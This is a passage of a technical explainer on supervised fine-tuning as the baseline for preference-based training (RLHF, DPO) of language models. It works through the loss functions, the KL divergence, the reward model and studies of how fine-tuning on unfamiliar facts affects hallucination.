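# Maximum likelihood fine-tuning as the baseline for preference-based training of language models

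## What are maximum likelihood fine-tuning and preference-based training?

A large language model is a neural network that assigns probabilities to text. Its developers first train it on a very large body of documents, which is called pretraining, and then train it further to answer questions and follow instructions. Maximum likelihood fine-tuning and preference-based training are two methods used in this later stage. Maximum likelihood fine-tuning, better known as supervised fine-tuning (SFT), raises the probability that the model gives to example answers. Preference-based training uses comparisons in which someone has marked the better of two answers to the same prompt, and it makes the marked answer more probable relative to the other. Its best-known forms are reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) and direct preference optimisation (DPO).

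Developers usually apply the two in sequence. Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes current practice as SFT, then preference fine-tuning, then reinforcement learning on tasks whose answers a program can check. Because a preference method normally starts from an SFT model, papers that propose such methods normally report their gain over an SFT baseline, though which SFT model they use as the baseline varies.

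### The probability of an answer

A language model processes text as tokens, units the size of a word or part of a word. Given the tokens so far, it assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary. It generates text by drawing one token from this distribution, appending it to the text, and repeating. Meta's Llama 3 models have a vocabulary of 128,000 tokens and were pretrained on more than 15 trillion tokens, according to *Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback* (Zeng, Viano and colleagues, 2026).

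An answer is a sequence of tokens, so its probability is a product. With $x$ for the prompt, $y = (y_1, \dots, y_m)$ for the answer, $y_{<j}$ for the tokens before position $j$, and $\pi_\theta$ for the model with parameters $\theta$:

$$\pi_\theta(y \mid x) = \prod_{j=1}^{m} \pi_\theta(y_j \mid x, y_{<j})$$

Researchers call $\pi_\theta$ the policy, a term from reinforcement learning. The probability of a whole answer is the product of its token probabilities, so it is usually tiny. If a summary has 40 tokens and the model gives each a probability of one half, the whole summary has a probability of about one in a trillion. Practitioners therefore work with logarithms, which turn the product into a sum, and compare the probabilities of different answers.

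Pretraining maximises the log probability of the documents, which produces a model that continues documents. In Lambert's example, Llama 3.1 405B Base is prompted with an unfinished sentence about who was president of the United States in 2006. It supplies the name, then continues with unrelated dates and scraps of web pages. Tülu 3 405B, which has been post-trained, answers in two sentences and stops.

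### Supervised fine-tuning

SFT keeps the objective of pretraining and changes the text. The dataset $\mathcal{D}$ now consists of prompts, each with a demonstration, that is, an answer by a person or a stronger model for the trained model to imitate. The loss is the negative log probability of the demonstrations:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{SFT}}(\theta) = -\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim\mathcal{D}}\left[\sum_{j=1}^{m} \log \pi_\theta(y_j \mid x, y_{<j})\right]$$

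Dividing this by the number of tokens gives the cross-entropy loss, which is $\log 2$, or 0.69 per token, in the example of the 40-token summary. Xiao and Zhu (2026) explain in *Foundations of Large Language Models* that the loss covers only the answer's tokens. The network still processes the prompt as context.

The running example is a Reddit post from *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues, 2020), an OpenAI project that trained models to summarise Reddit posts. People who post on Reddit often add a short summary of their own. In this post, a twenty-year-old man has his first ever date tomorrow. He will cycle to the beach with a girl he met at a festival a few days ago, he is nervous, and he wants to know what to bring and what to do there. His own summary describes a first date after three years in a relationship, mentions the beach and his terror,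 and asks the same two questions. SFT uses that summary, word for word, as the target. The filtered dataset held 123,169 posts, each with such a summary.

During training, the model always predicts the next word from the training text so far, rather than from its own earlier predictions. Suppose that after "First date" it gives a probability of 30% to "ever" and 5% to "after". The training text has "after", so this position adds $-\log 0.05$, about 3.0, to the loss. The context for the next position is then "First date after", regardless of what the model would have written. This is called teacher forcing, which *Tight Sample Complexity of Transformers* (2026) credits to Williams and Zipser in 1989. It makes training efficient because every correct prefix is available in advance and the network can process all positions at once.

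*The pitfalls of next-token prediction* (2024) defines training and use as separate modes. In training, the model predicts each token from the true preceding tokens, while in use it predicts from the tokens it has already produced. A poor token in the output therefore becomes part of the context for everything after it. The same problem occurs in behaviour cloning, the imitation of an expert's recorded actions in robotics and control. Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Supervised Fine-Tuning versus Reinforcement Learning*, treat SFT as a close relative of behaviour cloning.

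There is a second way to describe what SFT does, and it helps with the comparison later on. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures how far a distribution $q$ lies from a distribution $p$:

$$\mathrm{KL}(p \,\|\, q) = \sum_y p(y) \log \frac{p(y)}{q(y)}$$

It is zero when the two are identical and positive otherwise. Now let $p(y \mid x)$ be the distribution from which the demonstrations come, here the summaries that Reddit authors would write for a given post. The expected SFT loss for that post splits into two terms:

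$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim p}\left[-\log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)\right] = H(p) + \mathrm{KL}(p \,\|\, \pi_\theta)$$

The entropy $H(p)$ measures how varied the authors' summaries are. It does not contain $\theta$, so training cannot change it, and any fall in the expected loss is a fall in the KL divergence by the same amount. A perfect SFT model would therefore produce each possible summary as often as the authors do, the careless ones included. (A real dataset has one summary per post, so training works with a sample from $p$ and has to generalise across posts.)

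### Preference pairs and the reward model

Stiennon and colleagues also print two machine-generated summaries of the beach post. In summary A, the poster is going to the beach with a girl he met a few days ago and asks what to bring and do. In summary B, he is cycling to the beach tomorrow for his first ever date, feels a bit nervous and excited, and asks for tips. Suppose a labeller prefers B because it keeps the detail that he has never been on a date. The dataset then gains a preference pair consisting of the post, B as the chosen answer $y_w$, and A as the rejected answer $y_l$. This pair records only that B is better than A, which doesn't imply that B is a good summary or that anyone should reproduce it.

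Such records are easier to get than demonstrations. Xiao and Zhu recommend them for behaviour that people find hard to demonstrate but easy to recognise, and Zeng and colleagues say demonstrations typically cost more. The judgements are noisy, though, so a usable theory of preferences has to allow for disagreement. In the Reddit project, the labellers agreed with the researchers on 77% of a set of comparisons, and the researchers agreed with each other on 73%, even though the team had trained the labellers and monitored their work.

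The standard choice is the Bradley–Terry model, which Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. It supposes that each answer has a score $r(x,y)$ and that the probability of one answer beating another depends on the difference of their scores:

$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \sigma(d), \qquad d = r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

Equal scores give 50%, a lead of 1 gives 73%, and a lead of 2 gives 88%. Zeng and colleagues trace the formula to a model of a judge who perceives each score with random error. If the errors are independent and follow the Gumbel distribution, a particular bell-like curve, the result is exactly the logistic function $\sigma$. Only differences between scores matter, so adding the same number to the scores of all answers to a prompt changes nothing. Because each answer has a single score, the model also cannot represent circular preferences,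 in which A usually beats B, B usually beats C and C usually beats A.

Nobody observes the scores, so developers train a second network, the reward model $r_\phi$, to estimate them. Stiennon and colleagues took their SFT model and added a layer that outputs one number for a post and a summary. They then minimised

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{RM}}(\phi) = -\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,y_w,y_l)}\left[\log \sigma\big(r_\phi(x,y_w) - r_\phi(x,y_l)\big)\right]$$

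If the reward model scores B at 1.5 and A at 0.5, the loss on this pair is 0.31. If the scores are swapped, the loss is 1.31, and the gradient update raises B's score relative to A's.

### RLHF and its optimum

RLHF uses these scores to train the policy. Its objective combines a high reward with a penalty for departing from a frozen reference policy $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, usually the SFT model:

$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{x\sim\mathcal{D},\; y\sim\pi(\cdot\mid x)}\big[r_\phi(x,y)\big] - \beta\, \mathbb{E}_{x\sim\mathcal{D}}\big[\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi(\cdot\mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(\cdot\mid x)\big)\big]$$

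The policy itself generates the answers $y$ in this formula. It writes a summary, the reward model scores the complete text, and a reinforcement learning algorithm adjusts the policy's parameters to make high-scoring summaries more probable. In most early work that algorithm was proximal policy optimisation (PPO), which keeps each adjustment small. According to Stiennon and colleagues, the KL penalty discourages the policy from collapsing onto a single kind of answer and keeps its answers similar to the text the reward model was trained on.

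The objective has an exact solution. For a given prompt, define

$$\pi^*(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\, \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\, e^{\,r(x,y)/\beta}, \qquad Z(x) = \sum_y \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\, e^{\,r(x,y)/\beta}$$

where $Z(x)$ makes the probabilities sum to one. Substituting this into the objective turns it into $-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi^*) + \beta \log Z(x)$. The second term does not depend on $\pi$, and the first is largest, at zero, when $\pi = \pi^*$.

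The optimal policy is therefore the reference policy, here the SFT model, reweighted by score. Suppose the SFT model gives answers A and B equal probability, and B scores higher by 1. With $\beta = 1$, the optimal policy produces B 2.7 times as often as A, and with $\beta = 0.1$, about 22,000 times as often. An answer with zero probability under the SFT model still has zero probability under the optimal policy, however high its score. The SFT model is thus both a baseline in the later comparison and a factor in the formula for the optimal policy.

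The optimal policy is impractical to compute directly from the formula because the sum in $Z(x)$ runs over every possible answer. With a vocabulary of 128,000 tokens, there are about $10^{204}$ sequences of 40 tokens. RLHF approaches the optimum by sampling instead.

### From the optimum to DPO

Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, found a way to train on the pairs without sampling and without a separate reward model. They solve the formula for the optimum for the reward:

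$$r(x,y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi^*(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)} + \beta \log Z(x)$$

The troublesome $Z(x)$ depends on the prompt only, so it cancels when one subtracts the rewards of two answers to the same prompt:

$$r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l) = \beta \log \frac{\pi^*(y_w\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w\mid x)} - \beta \log \frac{\pi^*(y_l\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l\mid x)}$$

Bradley–Terry needs nothing but this difference. Putting it inside $\sigma$ gives the probability of the label in terms of policies. The last step replaces the unknown $\pi^*$ with the trainable $\pi_\theta$. Let $\Delta_\theta(y)$ stand for how far the log probability of an answer has moved from its value under the reference policy:

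$$\Delta_\theta(y) = \log \pi_\theta(y\mid x) - \log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)$$

The DPO loss is then the negative log likelihood of the labels:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}}(\theta) = -\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,y_w,y_l)}\Big[\log \sigma\big(\beta\,[\Delta_\theta(y_w) - \Delta_\theta(y_l)]\big)\Big]$$

Training usually starts with $\pi_\theta = \pi_{\text{ref}}$. Both values of $\Delta_\theta$ are then zero, and the loss on every pair is 0.69, which corresponds to a 50% chance that either response wins. Suppose that with $\beta = 0.1$ training raises the log probability of B by 5 and lowers that of A by 5. The difference between these changes is 10, which becomes 1 when multiplied by $\beta$, so the policy now implies a 73% chance that B wins. The result is the same if the log probability of B falls by 5 and that of A falls by 15, because the loss depends only on the difference between the two changes.

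The derivation assumes that preferences follow the Bradley–Terry model and that the policy can be any distribution over responses. Rafailov and colleagues prove that, under mild conditions, a reward written in this form can represent any set of preferences that Bradley–Terry allows. Whether people's preferences fit Bradley–Terry is an empirical question, and *Preference learning made easy* (2025) points out that they need not.

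### Likelihood of the text, likelihood of the label

The reward-model loss is a maximum likelihood loss, and Rafailov and colleagues describe DPO in the same terms, so the usual contrast between "maximum likelihood" and "preference" training is a little misleading. SFT raises the likelihood of the text given the prompt, while reward modelling and DPO raise the likelihood of the preference label given the prompt and both texts.

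| Method | Training record for the beach post | What training maximises |
|---|---|---|
| SFT | The post and its author's summary | The probability of that summary |
| Reward model | The post, summaries A and B, the label "B is better" | The probability of the label under the scores |
| RLHF policy step | The post, fresh summaries by the policy, their scores | Expected score, minus the KL penalty |
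| DPO | The post, summaries A and B, the label "B is better" | The probability of the label under the policy |

A preference label carries less information than a demonstration. If the model gives each token a probability of one half, a 40-token demonstration carries 40 bits, while a label choosing between two answers carries at most one bit on average. But the label shows which answer was judged better, and a demonstration on its own contains no text marked as worse.

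Jiang and colleagues describe the difference in terms of rewards. They show that the gradient of the SFT loss equals that of a reinforcement learning problem in which only the exact demonstration gets a reward. That reward is one divided by the demonstration's current probability, and every other answer gets zero. Summary B therefore gets zero, because the post's author did not write it. A reward model, by contrast, can give B a high score and a close paraphrase of B nearly the same score.

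The two methods also use the KL divergence in opposite directions, which affects which errors they penalise most heavily. SFT minimises $\mathrm{KL}(p\,\|\,\pi_\theta)$, with the data first, which most authors call the forward direction. RLHF minimises $\mathrm{KL}(\pi_\theta\,\|\,\pi^*)$, with the model first, which is the reverse direction. Zeng and colleagues at one point call the penalty $\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}})$ "forward", though most authors would call it reverse.

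If a target splits evenly between two summaries and a model gives one of them 99% and the other 1%, the forward divergence is 1.61 and the reverse divergence is 0.64. As the 1% shrinks to zero, the forward divergence grows without limit, while the reverse divergence never passes 0.69. If the model instead covers both summaries equally but puts 10% of its probability on a bad third one, to which the target gives a probability of one in a million, the forward divergence is only 0.11 and the reverse divergence is 1.06. Forward KL therefore favours a model that covers everything in the data, even if it produces some bad output, while reverse KL favours a model that keeps to answers the target rates highly, even if it loses variety. Researchers call these tendencies mass-covering and mode-seeking.

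It is less clear how much of RLHF's advantage this explains. *On a Connection Between Imitation Learning and RLHF* (2025) argues that SFT on the chosen answers and RLHF would arrive at the same policy if the data covered every possible answer and computation were unlimited, and that the direction of the KL divergence matters because neither condition holds. In that argument, both methods target the distribution of chosen answers. When the demonstrations come from another source, as the Reddit posters' summaries do, the targets differ too, and no amount of data would make the two policies match. A training recipe can also use both directions. *All Roads Lead to Likelihood* (2025) writes fine-tuning in general as a forward KL term that fits the data plus a reverse KL term that keeps the policy close to the reference.

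### Win rate

The two losses are in different units, so comparing the trained models takes a common measure. The usual one is the win rate, the share of comparisons in which a judge prefers the answer of one policy, $\pi$, to that of a stated opponent, $\pi'$:

$$W(\pi, \pi') = \mathbb{E}_{x}\;\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi(\cdot\mid x),\; y'\sim\pi'(\cdot\mid x)}\big[P(y \succ y' \mid x)\big]$$

Two identical policies have a win rate of 50%. *Preference learning made easy* argues that win rate is the only kind of evaluation based on preference data alone. Accuracy at ranking a stored set of pairs, for instance, ignores how rarely the model might write either text.

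A win rate is hard to interpret without knowing the opponent and the judge. Stiennon and colleagues asked people to compare each model's summaries with those written by Reddit users, so the difference between their figures for an SFT model and an RLHF model does not come from a direct comparison of the two. In 2023, Rafailov and colleagues used GPT-4 as the judge and checked its judgments against people's. On summaries from their DPO model, GPT-4 agreed with the human raters 67% or 70% of the time, depending on its prompt, while the raters agreed with each other 65% of the time. With the simpler prompt, GPT-4 favored long and repetitive summaries more than people did.

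When a preference-trained model beats its SFT baseline, the preference labels may be only part of the reason. The preference-trained model has usually also trained on more text, some of which consists of rejected answers, and in RLHF the model itself wrote much of that text. The better result therefore doesn't show by itself what the preference labels add beyond imitation.

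## What does cross-entropy fine-tuning change in a pretrained model?

SFT minimises a sum of losses, one for each token of each demonstration, so its effect is easiest to see on a single token. At every position the network gives each token $k$ in its vocabulary a score $z_k$, and the softmax function turns the scores into probabilities:

$$p_k = \frac{e^{z_k}}{\sum_i e^{z_i}}$$

Let $t$ be the token that the demonstration has at this position. The loss is $-\log p_t$, which equals $-z_t + \log \sum_i e^{z_i}$, and its derivative with respect to each score is

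$$\frac{\partial \mathcal{L}}{\partial z_k} = p_k - \mathbb{1}[k = t]$$

where the last term is 1 for the target token and 0 for every other. The gradient is thus the predicted distribution minus a distribution with all its probability on the target.

### One update, worked through

Suppose a summary of the beach post so far reads "First date tomorrow and I feel", and the vocabulary has only three tokens. The model gives "nervous" probability 0.6, "bored" 0.3 and "anxious" 0.1, and the next token in the demonstration is "anxious". A gradient descent step of size 1 on the scores lowers the score of "nervous" by 0.6 and that of "bored" by 0.3, and raises that of "anxious" by 0.9.

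| Next token | Probability before | Gradient on the score | Probability after |
|---|---|---|---|
| nervous | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.41 |
| bored | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.28 |
| anxious (target) | 0.10 | −0.90 | 0.31 |

The loss falls from 2.30 to 1.18. Had the demonstration said "nervous", the gradient on that score would have been −0.4, and the step would have raised its probability from 0.60 to 0.74. For a target that already has a probability of 0.99, the gradient is −0.01. Most of the change in SFT therefore comes from tokens that had a low probability under the model.

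Some researchers consider this emphasis excessive. Jiang and colleagues describe a variant called DFT, which multiplies each token's loss by the probability that the model currently gives that token. In the example, this would shrink the correction to a tenth of its size. The multiplication also cancels the factor of one over the probability that appears when one writes SFT as a reinforcement learning problem.

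A step multiplies each probability by the exponential of the change in its score, then rescales them all to sum to one. A token at 10% can become a leading candidate in one step. If "anxious" had started at one in a million, with the rest split 60 to 40 between the other two words, the same step would have left it below five in a million. Repeating the step can still raise such a token's probability, because the gradient of the loss with respect to its score stays close to −1 until that probability is no longer small.

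### Why a few thousand examples can redirect a large model

Real training can't set the scores directly. It changes the network's weights, and because every prompt passes through the same weights, a correction on one prompt also alters the predictions on others. Kaplan, Gekhman and colleagues (2026), in *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It*, derive the size of this side effect in a simplified model of how a network stores facts. They represent the subject $x$ of a question by a vector $k_x$ and each possible answer $y$ by a vector $u_y$, and they compute the score of an answer as $u_y^\top W k_x$, with one matrix $W$ for all subjects. A cross-entropy step with learning rate $\eta$ on subject $x_j$ with target $a_j$ then changes the score of answer $y$ for another subject $x_h$ by

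$$\eta\,\langle u_y,\; u_{a_j} - \bar{u}_j \rangle \cdot \langle k_{x_j},\, k_{x_h} \rangle$$

Here $\bar{u}_j$ is the average answer vector under the model's current prediction, so $u_{a_j} - \bar{u}_j$ is again the target minus the prediction. The second factor measures how similar the two subjects' internal representations are, and the side effect is zero when that similarity is zero.

The formula concerns facts, but the same reasoning suggests why SFT needs so little data to change a model's general manner. The network probably represents the point where an answer should begin similarly across prompts, so corrections at that point in a few thousand demonstrations carry over to prompts outside the dataset. The model has also already learned the behaviour to be strengthened, since pretraining text includes questions with good answers, along with exam papers in which one question follows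 another. Lin, Ravichander and colleagues (2023), in *The Unlocking Spell on Base LLMs*, list what an untuned model tends to do with a question: it repeats the question, adds more questions, supplies related context, or answers in a way that people don't much like. SFT has to shift probability from these continuations towards good answers, which takes far less data than teaching the model English or geography.

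### Which tokens change

According to the superficial alignment hypothesis, a model gets nearly all its knowledge and abilities from pretraining, while later training teaches it a format for talking to users. The claim got this name in 2023 with LIMA, a model fine-tuned on only 1,000 curated examples.

Lin and colleagues tested the hypothesis token by token. A tuned model answered 1,000 prompts, always choosing its most probable next token. At each position, they gave the untuned model the prompt and the answer so far, and checked how highly it ranked the tuned model's choice. For Llama-2-7b and its chat version, the choice ranked first at 77.7% of positions and in the top three at 92.2%. The chat version had been through RLHF, but the results were similar for two pairs that differ only by SFT: Vicuna-7b with its Llama-2 base, and Mistral-7b with its Instruct version. Tokens that ranked below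 third were mostly words such as "However", "Here" and "cannot". In one answer, the two models agreed on the word "Chihuahua" and on the dog's weight and length.

Lin and colleagues took these figures as direct support for the hypothesis. The figures fit the idea of reweighting, but they are weaker evidence that the change is superficial. The untuned model was given the tuned model's answer up to each position, so once tuning had produced a helpful opening, the untuned model only had to continue it. The shifted positions, about 5% to 8% of the total, also amount to 10 to 16 tokens in a 200-token answer, and a word like "cannot" can decide whether the user gets an answer at all. The shifts were largest near the beginning, where such decisions are made. *Nudging* (2024) repeated the ranking test on Llama-2-70b, Gemma-2-27b and OLMo-7b and found that tuned and untuned models disagree more often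 where the untuned model's first choice has a low probability. The softmax function makes this likely, since a small change in scores can change which token ranks first when the probabilities are close, but rarely when one token is far ahead.

A later experiment gives clearer reason to doubt that fine-tuning teaches only style. In *Select and Improve*, Krishnamurthy, Huang and Rajaraman (2026) fine-tuned Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct on 2,048 solved problems in an unfamiliar arithmetic, where shuffled symbols stood for the numbers 0 to 10. In some problems the model had to find the result of applying a list of operations to a starting number, and in others it had to find the starting number from the result. One model was trained on solutions that always worked forwards through the operations, another on solutions that always worked backwards, and a third on a random mix of the two methods. All three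 models got about 80% of new problems right. The forward model solved nearly all the problems that suit forward reasoning and 60% to 65% of the others. The backward model showed the reverse pattern, and the mixed model often chose the wrong method.

The researchers then applied reinforcement learning with longer problems, rewarding correct final answers. The forward model levelled off at about 60% and the backward model at about 50%, while the mixed model reached at least 95%, because it learned which method to use for which problem. The content of a small SFT dataset had thus fixed which methods were available later, and the accuracy of the fine-tuned models gave no hint of it. (The task is artificial and the model small, so the figures themselves won't transfer to ordinary assistants.)

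SFT can also make a model produce text that it practically never produced before. In *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models*, Clay, Gollapudi and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned Qwen3-8B on film quotations, a fifth of which were the same line about life and a box of chocolates. The untuned model did not produce this line once in 10,000 samples, but the fine-tuned model produced it in 42.8% of samples. Reinforcement learning that rewarded only the exact quotation then raised this to 100%, but it achieved nothing when it started from the untuned model, because it can only reinforce what the model samples. SFT supplies the text itself, and its gradient is largest when the text is improbable. The quotation is famous and was presumably in the pretraining data, so SFT only had to make the model more likely to give it in reply to this prompt.

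### Does SFT make the output less varied?

The entropy of a next-token distribution is zero when one token has all the probability. With three tokens, it is highest, at 1.10, when they are equally likely. The worked update raised the entropy from 0.90 to 1.08 because it favoured an improbable token. SFT therefore has no built-in tendency to narrow the output. It does so where the demonstrations vary less than the model's predictions, as they usually do in how answers open.

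Clay and colleagues used entropy to compare checkpoints of OLMo 3, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI. They expected each stage of training to lower the entropy and so make the model more resistant to a corrupted signal. To test this, they trained the pretrained, SFT and DPO checkpoints by reinforcement learning on 10,000 varied prompts, with random numbers as rewards. Entropy rose in all three, first in the pretrained model, then in the SFT model and last in the DPO model. The SFT model's entropy jumped at about step 400, and its scores on mathematics, general knowledge and instruction following collapsed at the same time.

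We would expect that order if SFT narrows the output and DPO narrows it further. The evidence is indirect, though, because the checkpoints also differ in other ways that might delay the damage. Low entropy also does not mean high quality. When the researchers used random rewards on 100 mathematics prompts, the SFT model's entropy fell slightly, and its accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, dropped from 86% to about 32%.

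### One right answer or many

Fine-tuning became standard on narrower tasks than conversation. In 2018 OpenAI pretrained its first GPT model on books and then fine-tuned a separate copy for each task, such as judging whether one sentence follows from another. In 2021 Google researchers fine-tuned a single model, FLAN, on about 60 existing datasets rephrased as instructions. It did better than the untuned model on most of the kinds of task they had left out of training. This method became known as instruction tuning. Today's SFT datasets extend it to open-ended requests answered in free text.

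Maximum likelihood suits older tasks that have one correct answer. If a film review is either positive or negative and the label is a single token, the developer cares about the probability of the correct label. A loss below 0.69 means that the correct label has more than half the probability, so it is the model's first choice. Likelihood also suits extracting a date from a contract, because every other date is wrong and lowering their probability does no harm.

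In the beach summary, "nervous" was as good a choice as "anxious", and only "bored" was wrong. The update lowered the probability of "nervous" by 0.19 and that of "bored" by 0.02. The probability of an acceptable word therefore rose only from 0.70 to 0.72, while the loss fell by almost half. Over many demonstrations, SFT matches the proportions in which people use "anxious" and "nervous". Readers of the summary don't care about these proportions, but the loss gives them the same weight as the difference between a right word and a wrong one. In a long answer, a large share of positions involve choices like this, so the loss becomes a poor guide to the quality of the answer.

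### Facts that the model does not know

A question with a single right answer can still make a bad demonstration if the model doesn't know the answer. Several researchers, including OpenAI co-founder John Schulman, suspected that such examples teach a model to make things up. Gekhman, Yona and colleagues (2024) ran the first controlled test of this, on Google's PaLM 2-S, in *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?*

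They used short factual questions built from Wikidata, such as where a place is or who founded a company. To find out which questions the untuned model could already answer, they put each one to it in ten prompts with different worked examples, and took the most probable answer and 16 random samples for each prompt. They classed a fact as unknown if none of the 170 answers was right, which was the case for 36% of the questions. They then fine-tuned the model on datasets of equal size with different shares of unknown facts, and tested it on questions about other facts.

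The model learned the unknown examples much more slowly than the known ones. When the researchers stopped training at the best point, after 5 to 10 passes through the data, it had learned few of the unknown examples and they did almost no harm. With 50 passes it learned them all. Accuracy on the test questions then fell from 43.0% to 38.8% for a dataset that was half unknown, and from 37.5% to 25.8% for one that was entirely unknown. In the latter case, accuracy on facts that the untuned model had always got right dropped from 95.6% to 55.8%. A linear formula described the results well:

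$$\text{accuracy} \approx 36.9 + 7.3\,\frac{N_{\text{known}}}{|D|} - 8.3\,\frac{N_{\text{unknown}}}{|D|}$$

The two $N$ are the numbers of known and unknown examples the model had learned, and $|D|$ is the size of the dataset. The model also got worse at kinds of questions absent from training. For example, learning the locations of unfamiliar places made its answers about the founders of companies worse.

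In a result that bears on the superficial alignment hypothesis, Gekhman and colleagues found that the best training set consisted of facts that the model got right under some prompts and wrong under others. Training on these facts instead of the ones the model knew most securely raised accuracy on similar test facts from 60.1% to 69.9%, although the answer format was the same in both cases. The researchers conclude that fine-tuning teaches more than format, since the choice of examples affects how well a model uses what it learned in pretraining.

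Kaplan and colleagues have since reproduced the main finding on Qwen 2.5 and Llama 3.1 models, and looked for the cause. They trained a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model on 8,000 known and 8,000 unknown facts. Accuracy on other facts known before training reached 93% within the first two passes through the data, then fell by about 15 points as the model learned the unknown facts. Training without the unknown facts produced no such fall.

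If the model was learning to guess, the kind of unknown fact should make little difference. To test this, the researchers taught it invented places in real countries. Some had names built from pieces of real place names, such as "Bergadena", and others had random codes, such as "Loc_fcfb46ee". With a million invented facts, the name-like places reduced accuracy on real places by up to 39 points, while the codes reduced it by at most 4. At 10,000 facts, the researchers also tried hybrids of name and code. There, the drop in accuracy grew steadily with the similarity between the invented and real places in the untuned model's internal representations, as the formula with the two vectors predicts. For example, learning that Bergadena is in Greece also pushes the model's answer for Milan towards Greece.

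Similarity of wording also seems to matter. Dang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding New-Knowledge-Induced Factual Hallucinations in LLMs*, invented people with a birth year, a death year, a university and a field of study. They first trained the model on some of the biographies, so they knew exactly which facts were new to it. When every example about one attribute was new, the model's accuracy on that attribute fell by more than half for people it already knew. Even a few new facts did serious damage if the training set had no familiar examples of the same attribute. The damaged models attended less to the person's name when producing the answer, and the errors spread mainly to questions with similar wording. Adding a few known facts near the end of training restored much of the attention and the accuracy.

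Other remedies restrict the update. Kaplan and colleagues added a penalty on the KL divergence between the model and a snapshot taken after one pass through the known facts. This reduced the loss of old facts from about 15 points to 2, and the model still learned the new ones. With the penalty, accuracy on known facts was 85.2% after training on 15,000 examples from Alpaca, an ordinary instruction dataset, compared with 79.5% after standard SFT and 82.0% before any tuning. Answer quality, as judged by a language model, did not fall. The KL penalty in RLHF comes too late to prevent this forgetting, since it usually keeps the policy close to the finished SFT model, which has already lost some of the facts.

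These experiments explain the loss of known facts better than the invention of false ones. Kaplan and colleagues count an error as a hallucination only if the model answered the question correctly before fine-tuning, which excludes confident wrong answers to questions it could never answer. Gekhman and colleagues came closer to studying invention when they replaced the answers to unknown training questions with "I don't know". The model then answered 56% to 59% of the test questions and got 61.8% of those right, however long it trained.

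In *Stick to What You Know*, Becker, Kemmler and colleagues (2026) studied longer answers. They split the responses in a real instruction dataset into single claims and tested whether Qwen3-4B-Base could recall each one. They then built training sets with the same prompts and 302 refusals but different shares of known claims. The models trained on these sets wrote short biographies of 500 people.

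| Known share of factual claims in training | Refusals (of 500) | Claims that the sources support | Supported share of claims |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 214 | 2,679 | 51.8% |
| 50% | 13 | 4,268 | 39.5% |
| 0% | 4 | 3,680 | 39.1% |

The benefit appeared only when all the unknown claims were removed, unlike the linear relation in the 2024 experiment. Much of it came from caution, since the model with the best record refused over two-fifths of the requests and gave the fewest correct facts in total. The number of refusals in training was the same throughout, so it cannot explain the change in behaviour. Perhaps a model can learn when to refuse only if the answers it imitates stay within what it knows. The training responses also differed somewhat in length, which the experiment did not control for.

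Becker and colleagues also compared this kind of filtering with preference training, using the 7-billion-parameter OLMo 3. Sources supported 30.7% of the claims in biographies written by the official SFT checkpoint and 45.7% of those written by the official DPO checkpoint. A model trained only with SFT, on responses stripped of claims that the base model could not recall, reached 47.3%, but it made fewer supported claims than the DPO model (3,730 versus 5,230). The comparison is loose because the official checkpoints were trained on different data, but it suggests that the apparent gain in factual accuracy from preference training comes partly from correcting the effects of demonstrations that contained claims the model did not know.

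## Why can a likelier answer be one that people like less?

Demonstrations that state facts the model doesn't know are a problem with the data, and a developer can filter them out. In 2020, Stiennon and colleagues described three problems more closely tied to the training objective. The loss doesn't distinguish important errors from unimportant ones. The model has to assign probability to every demonstration, including the poor ones. And when the model is used, it continues its own text, which may differ from anything it saw in training. Each problem can be partly remedied without changing the loss, so experiments are needed to determine how much harm the three do in practice.

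### Errors that cost the same

The loss on a token depends only on the probability the model assigns to the target. Suppose a demonstration for the beach post uses "anxious" where the model assigns 5% to that word and 95% to "nervous". The loss is $-\log 0.05$, or 3.0 nats (units of information for natural logarithms). Elsewhere the demonstration gives the date as "tomorrow", and the model assigns 5% to that word and 95% to "yesterday". The loss and the gradient on the scores are the same in both places. When generating its own text, the model would usually write "nervous" in the first place, which no reader would mind, and "yesterday" in the second, which is false.

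A model that fitted the authors' distribution perfectly would write "yesterday" no more often than they do. The equal penalty matters because real training stops at an imperfect model, and the loss then influences which imperfections remain. Suppose a summary has one crucial fact and ten free choices of wording. One model gives the correct fact a probability of 0.99 and each of the authors' ten wordings 0.50, for a total loss of 6.94 nats. Another gives the fact only 0.50 and each wording 0.54, for a total of 6.86. The second model has the lower loss, even though it gets the fact wrong half the time.

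It is harder to say how often networks make this trade. In summarisation the facts are in the post, so a model can learn to copy the right ones while also learning the authors' style. The trade is probably worse where the facts have to come from memory.

Training on comparisons can weight errors by importance, because a labeller will reject a summary that gives the wrong day but may not care which adjective it uses. Stiennon and colleagues tested their reward model on pairs consisting of a summary and a copy with the people's roles reversed, so the two shared nearly all their words. The 6.7-billion-parameter model scored the original higher about 97% of the time.

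### Covering the poor demonstrations

SFT is mass-covering, so it reproduces poor demonstrations along with good ones. For example, suppose 60% of the reference summaries for a kind of post are good, split evenly among six wordings, and the other 40% are the same useless line, "Title says it all."

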